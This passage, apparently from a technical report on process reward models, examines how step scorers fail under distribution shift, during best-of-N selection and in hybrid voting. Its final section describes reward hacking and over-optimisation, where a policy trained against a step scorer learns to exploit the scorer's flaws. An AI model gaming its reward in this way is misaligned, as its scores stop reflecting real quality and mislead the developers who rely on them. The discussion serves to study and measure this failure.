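A label audit measures how well people or models labelled the training set, but not how a PRM trained on those labels will score steps unlike any in that set. A PRM trained on perfectly labelled school algebra might learn to detect arithmetic slips and sign errors. It could then accept almost every step in a proof about prime numbers, where a typical mistake is a missing case. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a PRM was trained on and those it scores in use.

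A change in the mix of problems can lower the share of errors a PRM catches, even if its accuracy on each kind of problem stays the same. Suppose a PRM catches 90% of the wrong steps in easy problems and 50% of those in hard ones. If 80% of the wrong steps come from easy problems, it catches 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% overall. If the policy later moves on to harder problems and the proportions reverse, it catches 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. A PRM that catches 82% of the wrong steps in both groups would catch 82% overall before and after the shift.

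If developers measure the model's error rate for each group of steps, as in a label audit, they can estimate its overall error rate on any new mix of groups by weighting each group's rate by its share of the mix. This works as long as the steps within each group still resemble the ones they tested.

### A separate test for each shift

Four kinds of shift matter most for PRMs, and each needs its own held-out test, meaning a test on data kept out of training.

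| Shift | How to build the test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | Leave whole subjects out of training, and have specialists label solutions in them | Correct and wrong steps get similar scores, so choosing answers with the PRM is no better than a majority vote |
| Harder problems | Train on problems the policy often solves, and test on ones it seldom solves | The PRM accepts nearly every step, including the wrong ones |
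| Another policy | Collect solutions to the same problems from a policy that wrote none of the training data | The PRM rejects sound steps in an unfamiliar style, or misses mistakes the old policy did not make |
| Longer or self-correcting reasoning | Group solutions by number of steps, and mark those that correct an earlier mistake | Scores of correct solutions fall with length, or stay low after a correction |

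Each test should change one thing and hold the rest as steady as possible, or a bad result will have several possible explanations. The developer should also fix the threshold for accepting a step before looking at the new data. Suppose correct steps in a new subject score about 0.45 and wrong ones about 0.20, both 0.30 lower than before. The PRM still ranks the steps well, but with a threshold of 0.5 it now rejects all of them. A new threshold would fix this, but if the scores of correct and wrong steps overlap, no threshold will separate them and the PRM needs new training data.

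### Subjects beyond mathematics

Lightman and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023, using recent American exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics (the AMC). The exams were newer than the model's pretraining data, so it could not have memorised them. For each question, a reward model chose one of 100 solutions, and only the final answer counted.

| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | PRM | Majority vote |
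|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The process reward model (PRM) did best on every exam, while the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting on three of the four. The PRM got about 27 more questions right than majority voting, but about 17 of those were from the AMC, the exam most like the PRM's training data. In physics and chemistry together, the PRM got 87 of 105 questions right and majority voting got 80. Lightman and colleagues conclude only that the PRM can tolerate "a modest amount of distribution shift", which seems fair.

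*VersaPRM* tested PRMs much further from mathematics, on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 8B generated 16 solutions to each question. Each solution's vote was weighted by its PRM score, and the answer with the highest total won. The table shows how many percentage points two mathematics PRMs added to a plain majority vote. Math-Shepherd was trained on rollout labels and the other PRM on PRM800K.

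| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with the PRM800K model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6% | +0.4 | +0.7 |

Each subject has at most 150 questions, so a one-point difference is one or two questions and the order of the subjects means little. It is clearer that the PRMs helped in subjects that involve calculation and did almost nothing elsewhere. This explains why the science exams in Lightman and colleagues' test were a mild shift.

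*VersaPRM* addressed this by training on all 14 subjects. A language model given the correct answers labelled about 84,000 solutions, and the resulting PRM gained 7.9% over majority voting in law, compared with 1.3% for the PRM800K model. The two PRMs were built on different language models, one of them specialised for mathematics, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data. A better-controlled experiment compared a PRM trained on the mathematics part of the new data with one trained on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The PRM trained on the mixed sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it.

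These results show that a PRM can learn to judge legal reasoning if its training data include law. Because the training and test questions came from the same 14 subjects, the results don't show how well it would judge reasoning in a subject missing from its training data. Measuring that would require training a PRM on 13 of the subjects and testing it on the 14th.

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether scoring each step is useful outside mathematics. They compared four verifiers built on the same language models. Two were process reward models (PRMs), which judge each step, and two were outcome models, which judge only the final result. Each pair had one classifier and one generative model. In mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, the classifier PRM beat the outcome classifier, and the generative models beat both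 classifiers. On MMLU-Pro, the classifier PRM lost its advantage, the generative PRM did poorly, and the generative outcome model did best overall.

The two tests differed in label quality as well as subject. The MMLU-Pro step labels came from *VersaPRM*'s data, and *VersaPRM* estimates from a manual check of 90 solutions that about 75% of the solutions were labelled correctly. The outcome labels came from an answer key and had no such noise. To test the effect of such noise, Lee and colleagues flipped some of PRM800K's labels at random. The classifier PRM got much worse, while the generative PRM held up well. Noise could therefore account for the classifier PRM's lost advantage, but the generative PRM's failure needs another explanation.

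### Long solutions and self-correction

Lee and colleagues trace that failure to the way they filtered the training data. A reasoning model wrote example checks of solutions, and they kept a check only if its verdicts matched the labels. Only one verdict had to match for the outcome model, but for the PRM every verdict up to the first error had to match, which is harder in a long solution. If each verdict matches with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, a check of a five-step solution passes the filter 59% of the time, and a check of a fifteen-step solution only 21%. The filter left 171,780 checks for the outcome model and 94,156 for the PRM, and it tended to remove the long solutions.

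The next table gives the Wasserstein distance between the lengths of the training and test solutions, which is roughly the average change in length needed to make the training solutions match the test solutions. The other columns show how each verifier's gain over a majority vote in a subject correlates with average solution length and with that distance.

| Verifier | Distance between training and test lengths | Correlation of gain with length | Correlation of gain with distance |
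|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome classifier | 0.202 | 0.316 | 0.345 |
| Classifier PRM | 0.202 | −0.058 | 0.048 |
| Generative outcome model | 0.532 | 0.399 | 0.082 |
| Generative PRM | 3.083 | −0.608 | −0.625 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.53 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the generative PRM's correlations are. Those correlations may also measure the same thing, since the filter removes the most from subjects with long solutions. Restoring the missing lengths and retraining would test the explanation directly. The results in mathematics do support it, though, because the filter brought the training lengths closer to the test lengths there and the generative PRM did well.

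This kind of failure is easy to miss because the filter improved the labels, so an audit would have found fewer errors in the surviving checks than in the original pool. Developers should therefore compare the lengths, subjects and difficulty of the training data before and after every filter.

Lee and colleagues also argue that PRMs have a more basic problem with length. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error stays below a fixed limit. The argument about outcome models is weak because the theorem assumes that their noise does not grow with length. But in the paper's tests, PRMs did lose more accuracy than outcome models as solutions got longer.

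Self-correction is one possible reason. In 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions, the annotators marked an error but the final answer is right. PRMs did particularly badly on this group when Lee and colleagues graded them by the final answer. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters helped the outcome models but made the PRMs worse, perhaps because the larger PRMs had learned more thoroughly that everything after a mistake is wrong. The outcome models did much worse when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so they were not simply recognising familiar answers.

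Lee and colleagues count any solution that contains an error but reaches the right answer as a recovery. This includes solutions that never correct the error and reach the answer by luck or by an invalid argument, which a PRM trained on validity ought to reject. A fair test of self-correction needs an extra label for whether a later step repairs the error.

### Frontier mathematics and new policies

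*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested step checking on much harder material. It used 80 problems from mathematical olympiads held in 2024 or later, with 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the strongest models of the time. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so knowing the result is not enough to check a solution.

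Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the PRM with the best published score on ProcessBench, had an F1 of 78.3 on that benchmark but 37.3 when it had to find the first error in these solutions. Llama 3.3 70B, prompted as a critic, fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it accepted about 98% of the error-free solutions but located only about 1% of the errors. GPT-5 scored 69.7, so the task was possible.

When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step, the results imply that the Qwen PRM accepted about 90% of correct steps but caught only 22% of wrong ones. The low catch rate may be partly due to a strict labelling rule that counts any step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong. But the prompted critics showed the same pattern. Weaker critics accepted more of the correct steps and caught fewer of the wrong ones, and the weakest approved nearly everything.

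In one of the missed errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that an equality holds at a single point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials, which would have to hold everywhere. An open model with 36 billion parameters accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B was barely better than a single verdict. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its F1 on individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Voting had worked well for *ScalePRM* on easier problems, so a verifier may be more likely to miss the same errors on every check as problems get harder.

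*Hard2Verify* differs from ProcessBench in problem difficulty, policy strength, the share of open-ended questions and label strictness. The drop from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify is a good reason for caution about using a PRM on such work, but it doesn't show which difference contributed most.

The results for each solution-writing model show the effect of the policy more clearly, because the three models worked on largely the same problems. All three, when used as verifiers, found errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, which were also the weakest. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Style or familiarity seems to matter for correct steps as well. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. A false rejection rate measured on one policy's solutions can therefore double on another's, even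 for largely the same problems.

A comparison between verifiers can still hold when the policy changes. Lee and colleagues trained verifiers on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, then had them choose among solutions by four other models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The generative outcome model still did best overall. This result can help a developer choose a type of verifier, but a developer who relies on a particular error rate has to measure it again for the new policy.

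### From easy problems to hard ones

If people can label only easy problems, a scorer trained on those labels might still work on hard ones. The idea is appealing because checking a solution often seems easier than finding one, and a hard problem may break down into steps that are each easy to judge.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained PRMs on MATH problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5, the two hardest. Weighting votes by the PRM's scores beat a plain majority vote, and the advantage was larger on the harder problems. With a 34-billion-parameter policy and 1,024 solutions per problem, the weighted vote reached 52.5% on MATH500, whose problems span all five levels. A plain vote over 256 solutions reached 46.0%.

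They also used the PRM as a reward when training a 7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of hard problems solved, out of 262, calculated from the published percentages.

| Training of the policy | With human step labels (PRM800K) | With rollout labels (Math-Shepherd) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32 | 39 |
| Rewards for right answers, easy problems only | 37 | 40 |
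| PRM rewards added, all problems | 39 | 42 |

The PRM added two problems in each case. Most of the improvement from training was on the easy problems. Before training, the policy could solve 39 hard problems. With a different training algorithm, iterative DPO, it solved 42 after training on easy problems, but only 28 when it also trained on hard problems with answers scored only by the PRM. So there is fairly good evidence that a PRM trained on easy problems can help choose among answers to harder ones, but only weak evidence that it can help train a policy to solve them.

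Later studies give mixed support for generalization from easy to hard problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that models trained on either easy or hard data did not consistently do well on the other. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also found that training on easy problems did not carry over to harder ones, although training on hard problems did help with easy ones. Both studies tested models that solve problems, so they are evidence against easy-to-hard generalization in scorers only if scorers generalize as solvers do.

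*Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests that a model's ability to solve problems is related to its ability to verify solutions. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also better at verifying. On the hardest problems, verification performance levelled off, and choosing a more capable verifier brought little benefit.

Pandit and colleagues are more hopeful. They found that their three models judged more of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly, and took this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this shows only that the models beat a weak baseline, a verifier that accepts every step.

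### Beyond the reach of gold labels

Sun and colleagues could tell that their scorer worked on hard problems because they had the answers and had only withheld them during training. A developer using a PRM on unsolved problems has no such answers to check against. They can measure its accuracy at each difficulty level that experts can still judge and extend the trend, but the trend might not continue. The PRM that led on ProcessBench, which includes olympiad problems, lost half its score when tested on newer olympiad problems and stronger policies.

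Yang and colleagues note that once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors. The gold labels are then less independent of the models they are used to check, and they will not reveal mistakes that the assisting model shares with the PRM.

There are two partial substitutes. A developer can plant errors in difficult proofs known to be sound and count how many the PRM catches, but this tests it only on the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. A developer can also record the PRM's scores on open problems now and compare them with later verdicts from experts or a proof checker. This second test uses real mistakes, but it can take years and covers only problems that are eventually resolved. Neither test measures the PRM's error rate on work that still has no verdict.

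### Whether a theorem can replace the test

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, offer a formula for the error of a PRM on new tasks. It is meant to explain why PRMs that Kamoi and colleagues trained on formal proofs also work on ordinary text. The formula is a PAC-Bayesian bound, which means that it holds with high probability and limits the average error of a whole family of models centred on the trained one. Slightly simplified, it is

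$$R_{\text{new}} \le \hat{R} + \Delta + D + 2DL + \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(4\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}} + 2C_m$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the error on the training labels, Δ is the share of labels that the formal tool gets wrong, and m is the number of labels. L measures how sharply the PRM's scores react to small changes in a step, K measures how far training moved the models from their starting point, and $C_m$ measures how easily models of this type can fit random noise. The bound fails with probability at most δ. More labels shrink the last two terms but do nothing about D, the distance between the old and new distributions of steps:

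$$D = \sup_{A} \left| P_{\text{train}}(A) - P_{\text{new}}(A) \right|$$

D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of steps. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Nearly all of Kamoi and colleagues' training steps are written in formal notation, but almost no steps in an ordinary mathematics solution are, so D is close to 1. The theorem's upper bound on the error rate is then about 100%, which makes it uninformative in the case the theorem was written to explain.

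Even a milder shift gives a loose bound. In the example of easy and hard problems, the mix of wrong steps moves from 80/20 to 20/80, so D is 0.6. An error rate does not need the term in L, and without it the bound allows the share of missed errors to rise from 18% to as much as 78%, while the actual share rises to 42%. The bound is loose because it has to cover the worst case, in which the PRM is always right about easy problems and always wrong about hard ones.

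The definition of D also covers only the steps, not their labels, so the bound assumes that a step's correct label is the same in both settings. That assumption is doubtful when the new task allows approximations that formal tools reject.

*VeriBound* gives no method for estimating D on a new task. A developer can find a lower limit on D by training a classifier to tell old steps from new ones. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on equal numbers of each, D is at least 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9. But a bound on the PRM's error needs an upper limit on D, and a classifier that fails to tell the steps apart does not provide one.

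The published values do not fit the theorem either. When D rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the formula should add at least 0.25 to the bound, but the reported bound rises by only 0.084, to 0.252, which is less than D alone. One table implies an average error of 21.4% on ProcessBench, while another gives an error of 7.8% and a bound of 15.2%, apparently for the same model. These numbers are not a good reason to trust a PRM on a new task. The only way to find the PRM's error rate there is still to have experts label a sample from that task.

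### When to audit again

An audit of a PRM describes one combination of tasks, policy and scorer. Yang and colleagues warn that when all of these change together, they can adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stalls or declines. Any of the following changes should trigger a new audit:

- **The policy changes.** This includes a new model, a new prompt that alters the style of the solutions, and further training of the old model, especially training against the PRM's own scores.
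- **The tasks change.** The developer adds a subject, or the policy's success rate on new problems falls below the range covered by the last audit.
- **The solutions change shape.** They become longer than the audited ones, or start to include guesses and corrections that earlier solutions left out.
- **The scorer changes.** The developer retrains the PRM, filters its data differently, or alters the threshold, the way of dividing solutions into steps or the rule for combining scores.
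- **The scores drift without an obvious cause.** The average score rises while the experts' spot checks show no improvement, or a classifier can easily tell this month's steps from the audited ones.

A new audit does not have to repeat all of the old one. If only the mix of known groups has changed, the developer can reweight the old error rates, as in the fall from 82% to 58%, and use a few fresh labels to confirm that the rates within each group still hold. A new group needs its own gold sample. With about 100 wrong steps in the sample, a catch rate of 50% has a margin of error of 10 percentage points, before adjusting for solutions that contain several errors. If a quarter of the steps are wrong, experts have to label about 400 steps to find 100 wrong ones.

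## Choosing among answers with an imperfect step scorer

The mildest use of a PRM is to choose among the policy's solutions without training the policy. In best-of-N, the policy writes N solutions to a problem. The developer combines each solution's step scores by one of the rules described earlier and keeps the solution with the highest overall score. In a guided search, the PRM scores partial solutions and the policy extends only the best ones. Because neither method trains the policy on the scores, it cannot learn to exploit them, but picking the highest of many scores still favours solutions that the PRM overrates.

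### How many accepted solutions are correct

Consider first a PRM that only accepts or rejects whole solutions. Let p be the share of the policy's solutions to a problem that are correct, t the rate at which the PRM accepts correct solutions, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Then a share p·t of all solutions are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)·f are wrong and accepted. Among the accepted solutions, the share that are correct is the limit given earlier for PRISM, with t in place of 1 − β and f in place of α:

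$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, 90% of accepted solutions are correct when the policy is right half the time (p = 0.5), but only 32% are when p = 0.05. In the second case, 50 of every 1,000 solutions are correct, and the PRM accepts 45 of them along with 95 of the 950 wrong ones. An exact verifier has f = 0, so everything it accepts is correct at any p. The learned scorer therefore falls furthest short of an exact verifier on the hardest problems, which is also where PRISM's reduction in false acceptance matters most.

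More attempts do not raise this limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if the developer submits a random accepted solution out of N, it is correct with probability

$$\frac{p\,t}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right), \quad s = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

The first factor is the share given above, and the second is the chance that the PRM accepts anything. The table gives the results for p = 0.05.

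| Attempts | At least one is correct | Learned scorer submits a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 30 | 79% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% |

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and averages over many problems can be misleading. Suppose half of the problems are easy (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.05). Overall, 89% of accepted solutions are correct, because most of them come from the easy problems. But if the developer submits one accepted solution per problem, only 65% of submissions are correct.

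The formula also assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent. It allows t and f to differ between problems, and they often change with difficulty in practice, so average rates can give a poor forecast. Iyengar used average rates to predict that nine verdicts per solution would add 10.0 points over one on GPQA, with language models as judges and 64 solutions per question. The actual gain was 4.8 points. On MATH-500, extra verdicts made almost no difference, since a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

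### The limits of resampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this ceiling on programming tasks. Models wrote programs until one passed the ordinary unit tests, and a larger set of tests then checked whether it was correct. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For some of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

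Stroebl and colleagues also penalized mistakes. A correct program scored 1, a wrong one scored −c, and submitting nothing scored 0. With c = 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. Submitting an accepted solution is worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% here. For a scorer with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, that requires a p of at least 31%. Stopping early can help because easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where acceptances are least reliable. The decline with further attempts was much slower for some model families than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

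In later tests that reused some of these programs, Iyengar found that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the HumanEval tests rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This fits the earlier finding because strong models also write far fewer wrong programs, so most of their programs that pass are still correct.

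For reward models that output a score, the problem was mainly the threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter policy more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each policy's correct answers passed, only 9 did.

A threshold can also lower an agent's success rate when it has only one attempt. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, requiring a score of at least 0.5 reduced the rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the scorer rejected correct patches. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every threshold Iyengar tried.

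### Taking the top score

The top-scoring solution can be much better or much worse than a random accepted one. With many attempts, the quality of the top-scoring solution depends almost entirely on the few solutions at the top of the scale. Suppose a PRM gives only three scores, distributed as follows.

| Score | Share of correct solutions | Share of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% |
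| 0.90 | 89% | 8% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 90% |

At a threshold of 0.5, this PRM has the same t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 as before. If half of the policy's solutions are correct, best-of-N (with ties broken at random) gives these results:

| N | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen solution is correct | 50% | 83% | 85% | 79% | 56% | 35% |

Accuracy rises at first because some solution usually scores 0.90. It then falls towards one third, the share of correct solutions among those that score 0.99. If most of the highest-scoring solutions were correct, accuracy would keep rising.

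Both patterns occur in practice. Iyengar tested Weaver, a system that combines many weak scorers. On MATH-500, Weaver's top choice was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, its top choice was correct about 43% of the time, worse than using a single judge verdict (46% to 49%).

Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) report in *SPRM* that one PRM's accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 11.1% to 7.6% as the number of solutions grew from 2 to 64, while majority voting rose from 12.2% to 23.6%. These figures need some caution because several other PRMs in the comparison have exactly the same accuracy at nearly every number of solutions, which may point to a fault in the set-up. The PRM that Bao and colleagues trained did much better. With 64 solutions, it beat majority voting on OlympiadBench and MMLU-STEM, tied on MATH500, and lost on GSM8K and Minerva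 Math.

### Ten PRMs and the majority vote

Gadetsky and colleagues used ten PRMs, including their own uPRM, to choose among eight answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gave to each problem. The last column gives the share of problems with at least one right answer among the eight, which is the highest accuracy any scorer could reach.

| Test set | Lowest PRM | Highest PRM | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
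| MATH-500 | 86.3% | 87.4% | 91.5% |
| Minerva Math | 46.6% | 47.4% | 55.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 45.9% | 48.4% | 60.3% |
| Average | 60.0% | 60.8% | 69.1% |

The averages differ by less than a point, although the PRMs were trained with human labels, rollouts, final answers or no labels. All ten miss more than eight points of possible improvement, and they miss the most on the hardest set.

The comparison does not include majority voting, which needs no scorer. In the tests by Ding and colleagues described earlier, several PRMs did little or no better than a majority vote among eight answers. Those tests used the same policy on partly different problems.

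Whether uPRM improves on voting depends heavily on the policy's strength. Gadetsky and colleagues compared the two on five other policies, with up to 256 answers per problem. They used uPRM in best-of-N and in diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which runs several separate beam searches to keep the candidates varied. For the two smallest policies, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, DVTS beat voting by 6.9 and 4.4 points, and best-of-N beat it by 2.8 and 1.5 points. For policies with 7 to 14 billion parameters, voting was hard to beat and DVTS did worse. A likely reason is that a very weak policy's most common answer is seldom right, while uPRM, built on a 14-billion-parameter model, can sometimes identify the right one.

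Guided search also cannot recover a correct partial solution after dropping it. If each of 20 rounds has a 5% chance of dropping the last correct one, a correct solution survives to the end only 36% of the time. Repeated sampling drops nothing along the way. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports results consistent with this. With one sample, PRM-guided search was over 20% ahead of repeated sampling, but it gained more slowly as the number of samples grew and eventually fell behind. The decline was worse on harder problems.

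### Combining votes and scores

Voting fails when the policy's most common answer is wrong. Choosing by PRM score can fail even when most solutions agree on the right answer, because the PRM may overrate a single wrong one. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) proposes two ways to combine voting with PRM scores. Both methods treat disagreement among the policy's answers as a sign of uncertainty and score a solution by its lowest step score.

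Hybrid Majority Reward (HMR) accepts the most common answer if at least half of the solutions give it, and otherwise takes the answer of the top-scoring solution. Weighted Reward Frequency (WRF) computes each answer's frequency and mean score, rescales both so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, and averages the two.

| Answer | Solutions | Highest score | Mean score | WRF total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
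| 12 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Voting picks 12. No answer has half of the solutions, so HMR picks 20, as best-of-N would. WRF picks 15, which is both common and highly rated. If there are only two answers, and one is more common but the other has the higher mean score, the rescaling gives each a total of 0.5, even if the vote was 100 to 28.

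Han and colleagues tested both rules with three PRMs on 500 MATH problems and 400 from GSMPlus, using up to 128 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Both hybrids consistently beat voting and best-of-N, and WRF was usually more reliable. The gains were at most a few points, partly because the selection rule could not change the result on many problems. All 128 answers were right on more than half of the MATH problems and wrong on about 100.

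On the remaining problems, voting was dependable when the right answer appeared more than 60 times and often failed when it appeared fewer than 20 times. The PRM picked some of the rare right answers that voting missed, but it also missed some of the common ones. Han and colleagues warn that a hybrid may not help, and could do harm, when voting performs poorly.

In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) found similar gains with a small model that scores whole solutions instead of steps. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Two hybrid methods chose an answer using both the scores and how often each answer appeared. One adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. The other uses their mean score and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarer answers.

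| Test set | Single answer | Majority vote | Top score | Summed scores | Mean score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.0% | 83.4% | 79.1% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 66.6% | 60.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| LiveBench Math | 62.1% | 67.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| GPQA | 56.9% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 65.0% | 65.6% |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer did worse than voting on all three mathematics sets, but combining the same scores with voting did better than voting alone. This gain was less than one problem out of 30 on each AIME set, but it appeared on all four sets tested.

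Hybrids also have theoretical support. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where a developer may submit k answers. It proves that neither voting nor best-of-N makes good use of larger k and N. It also proves that keeping only the frequent answers, then submitting the k with the highest scores, achieves the best possible worst-case error rate.

All of these hybrids need answers that a program can match to one another. Counting conclusions does not help to choose between two proofs of the same theorem, because both reach the same conclusion, and two research plans may have nothing to count. Voting is therefore hard to use on such tasks, which are the ones where developers most need a learned scorer.

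Programs pose a similar problem because two correct ones can look very different. Bao and colleagues trained a PRM on code and had it choose one of 32 programs for each of 134 problems. It chose a correct program 52.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for an outcome-trained scorer. A perfect scorer would have reached 57.2%. This shows that step scores can help without a vote, but the PRM's training labels came from unit tests.

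### Checks before relying on the scores

Where voting is possible, a PRM should be expected to beat it with the same total compute. Scoring 32 solutions with Montgomery and colleagues' small model added about 2% to the compute used to write them. A generative verifier used over 50% more compute than writing the solutions did, and that compute could have produced more solutions to vote on. Only problems on which the two methods disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 40 of 500 problems, and the PRM is right on 25 of those and voting on the other 15, the PRM leads by two percentage points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

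Developers should also plot accuracy against N, separately for easy and hard problems, up to the largest N they intend to use. If accuracy peaks and then falls, the scorer's mistakes have started to dominate, and N should stay below the point where the fall begins. A result at N = 8 cannot rule out such a fall at N = 256, as the invented PRM above illustrates. Tests outside mathematics often stop at a small N. For example, *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that its PRM beats voting on average on logical reasoning, but it tests this only at N = 8.

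On tasks without known answers, accuracy can't be plotted, so experts have to read a sample of the top-scoring solutions without seeing the scores. Auditing randomly chosen solutions is a poor substitute. The invented PRM gives only 1.5% of solutions a score of 0.99, so a random sample of 200 would contain about three of them. Yet with 256 attempts per problem, these solutions would make up 98% of those the PRM selects.

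## Training a model against the step scores

When a PRM only chooses among finished solutions, its mistakes affect which one the user sees, but using its scores as a training reward also makes the policy write more outputs that exploit the PRM's flaws.

Training a policy against a PRM creates a distribution shift towards solutions the PRM overrates. Suppose one solution in 1,000 contains an overrated habit, and each update multiplies the odds of the habit by 1.1. After about 73 updates, half of all solutions contain it. An audit of 200 random solutions before training would have had an 82% chance of missing it.

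Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, known as over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human judgment and supplied the labels for smaller reward models, and policies then trained against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the change in the large model's score followed the curve

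$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. By the time the policy has moved about 2.7 times that far, it has lost the whole gain.

DeepSeek's developers gave reward hacking as one reason for leaving PRMs out of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. They also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to label intermediate steps correctly. Retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy would have taken more resources and complicated training. They still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search. Other groups have since trained policies against step scorers, and their results show more precisely when this training fails.

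### A task with an exact score for reasons

Over-optimisation is hard to study because the true quality of each output is usually unknown. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can compute that quality. In this task, an access gate allows or blocks an AI agent's actions according to an ordered list of rules. The gate checks ten features of each request, such as the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. These features can combine in 124,416 ways. The model being trained sees the request, the rules and the gate's decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision.

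A program can try every combination of features, so it can work out which ones determined the decision. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values fixes the decision, whatever the other features are. It is a minimal reason if it stops being sufficient when it loses any feature. The exact reward combines two measures:

- precision, the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason;
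- recall, the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers.

The reward is the harmonic mean of an explanation's precision and recall, minus small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. One explanation cited eight features, including all three that mattered, so its precision was 3/8, its recall was 1, and its true score was 0.55. Grading the whole set of cited reasons at once is a simpler kind of process supervision than judging a long solution step by step.

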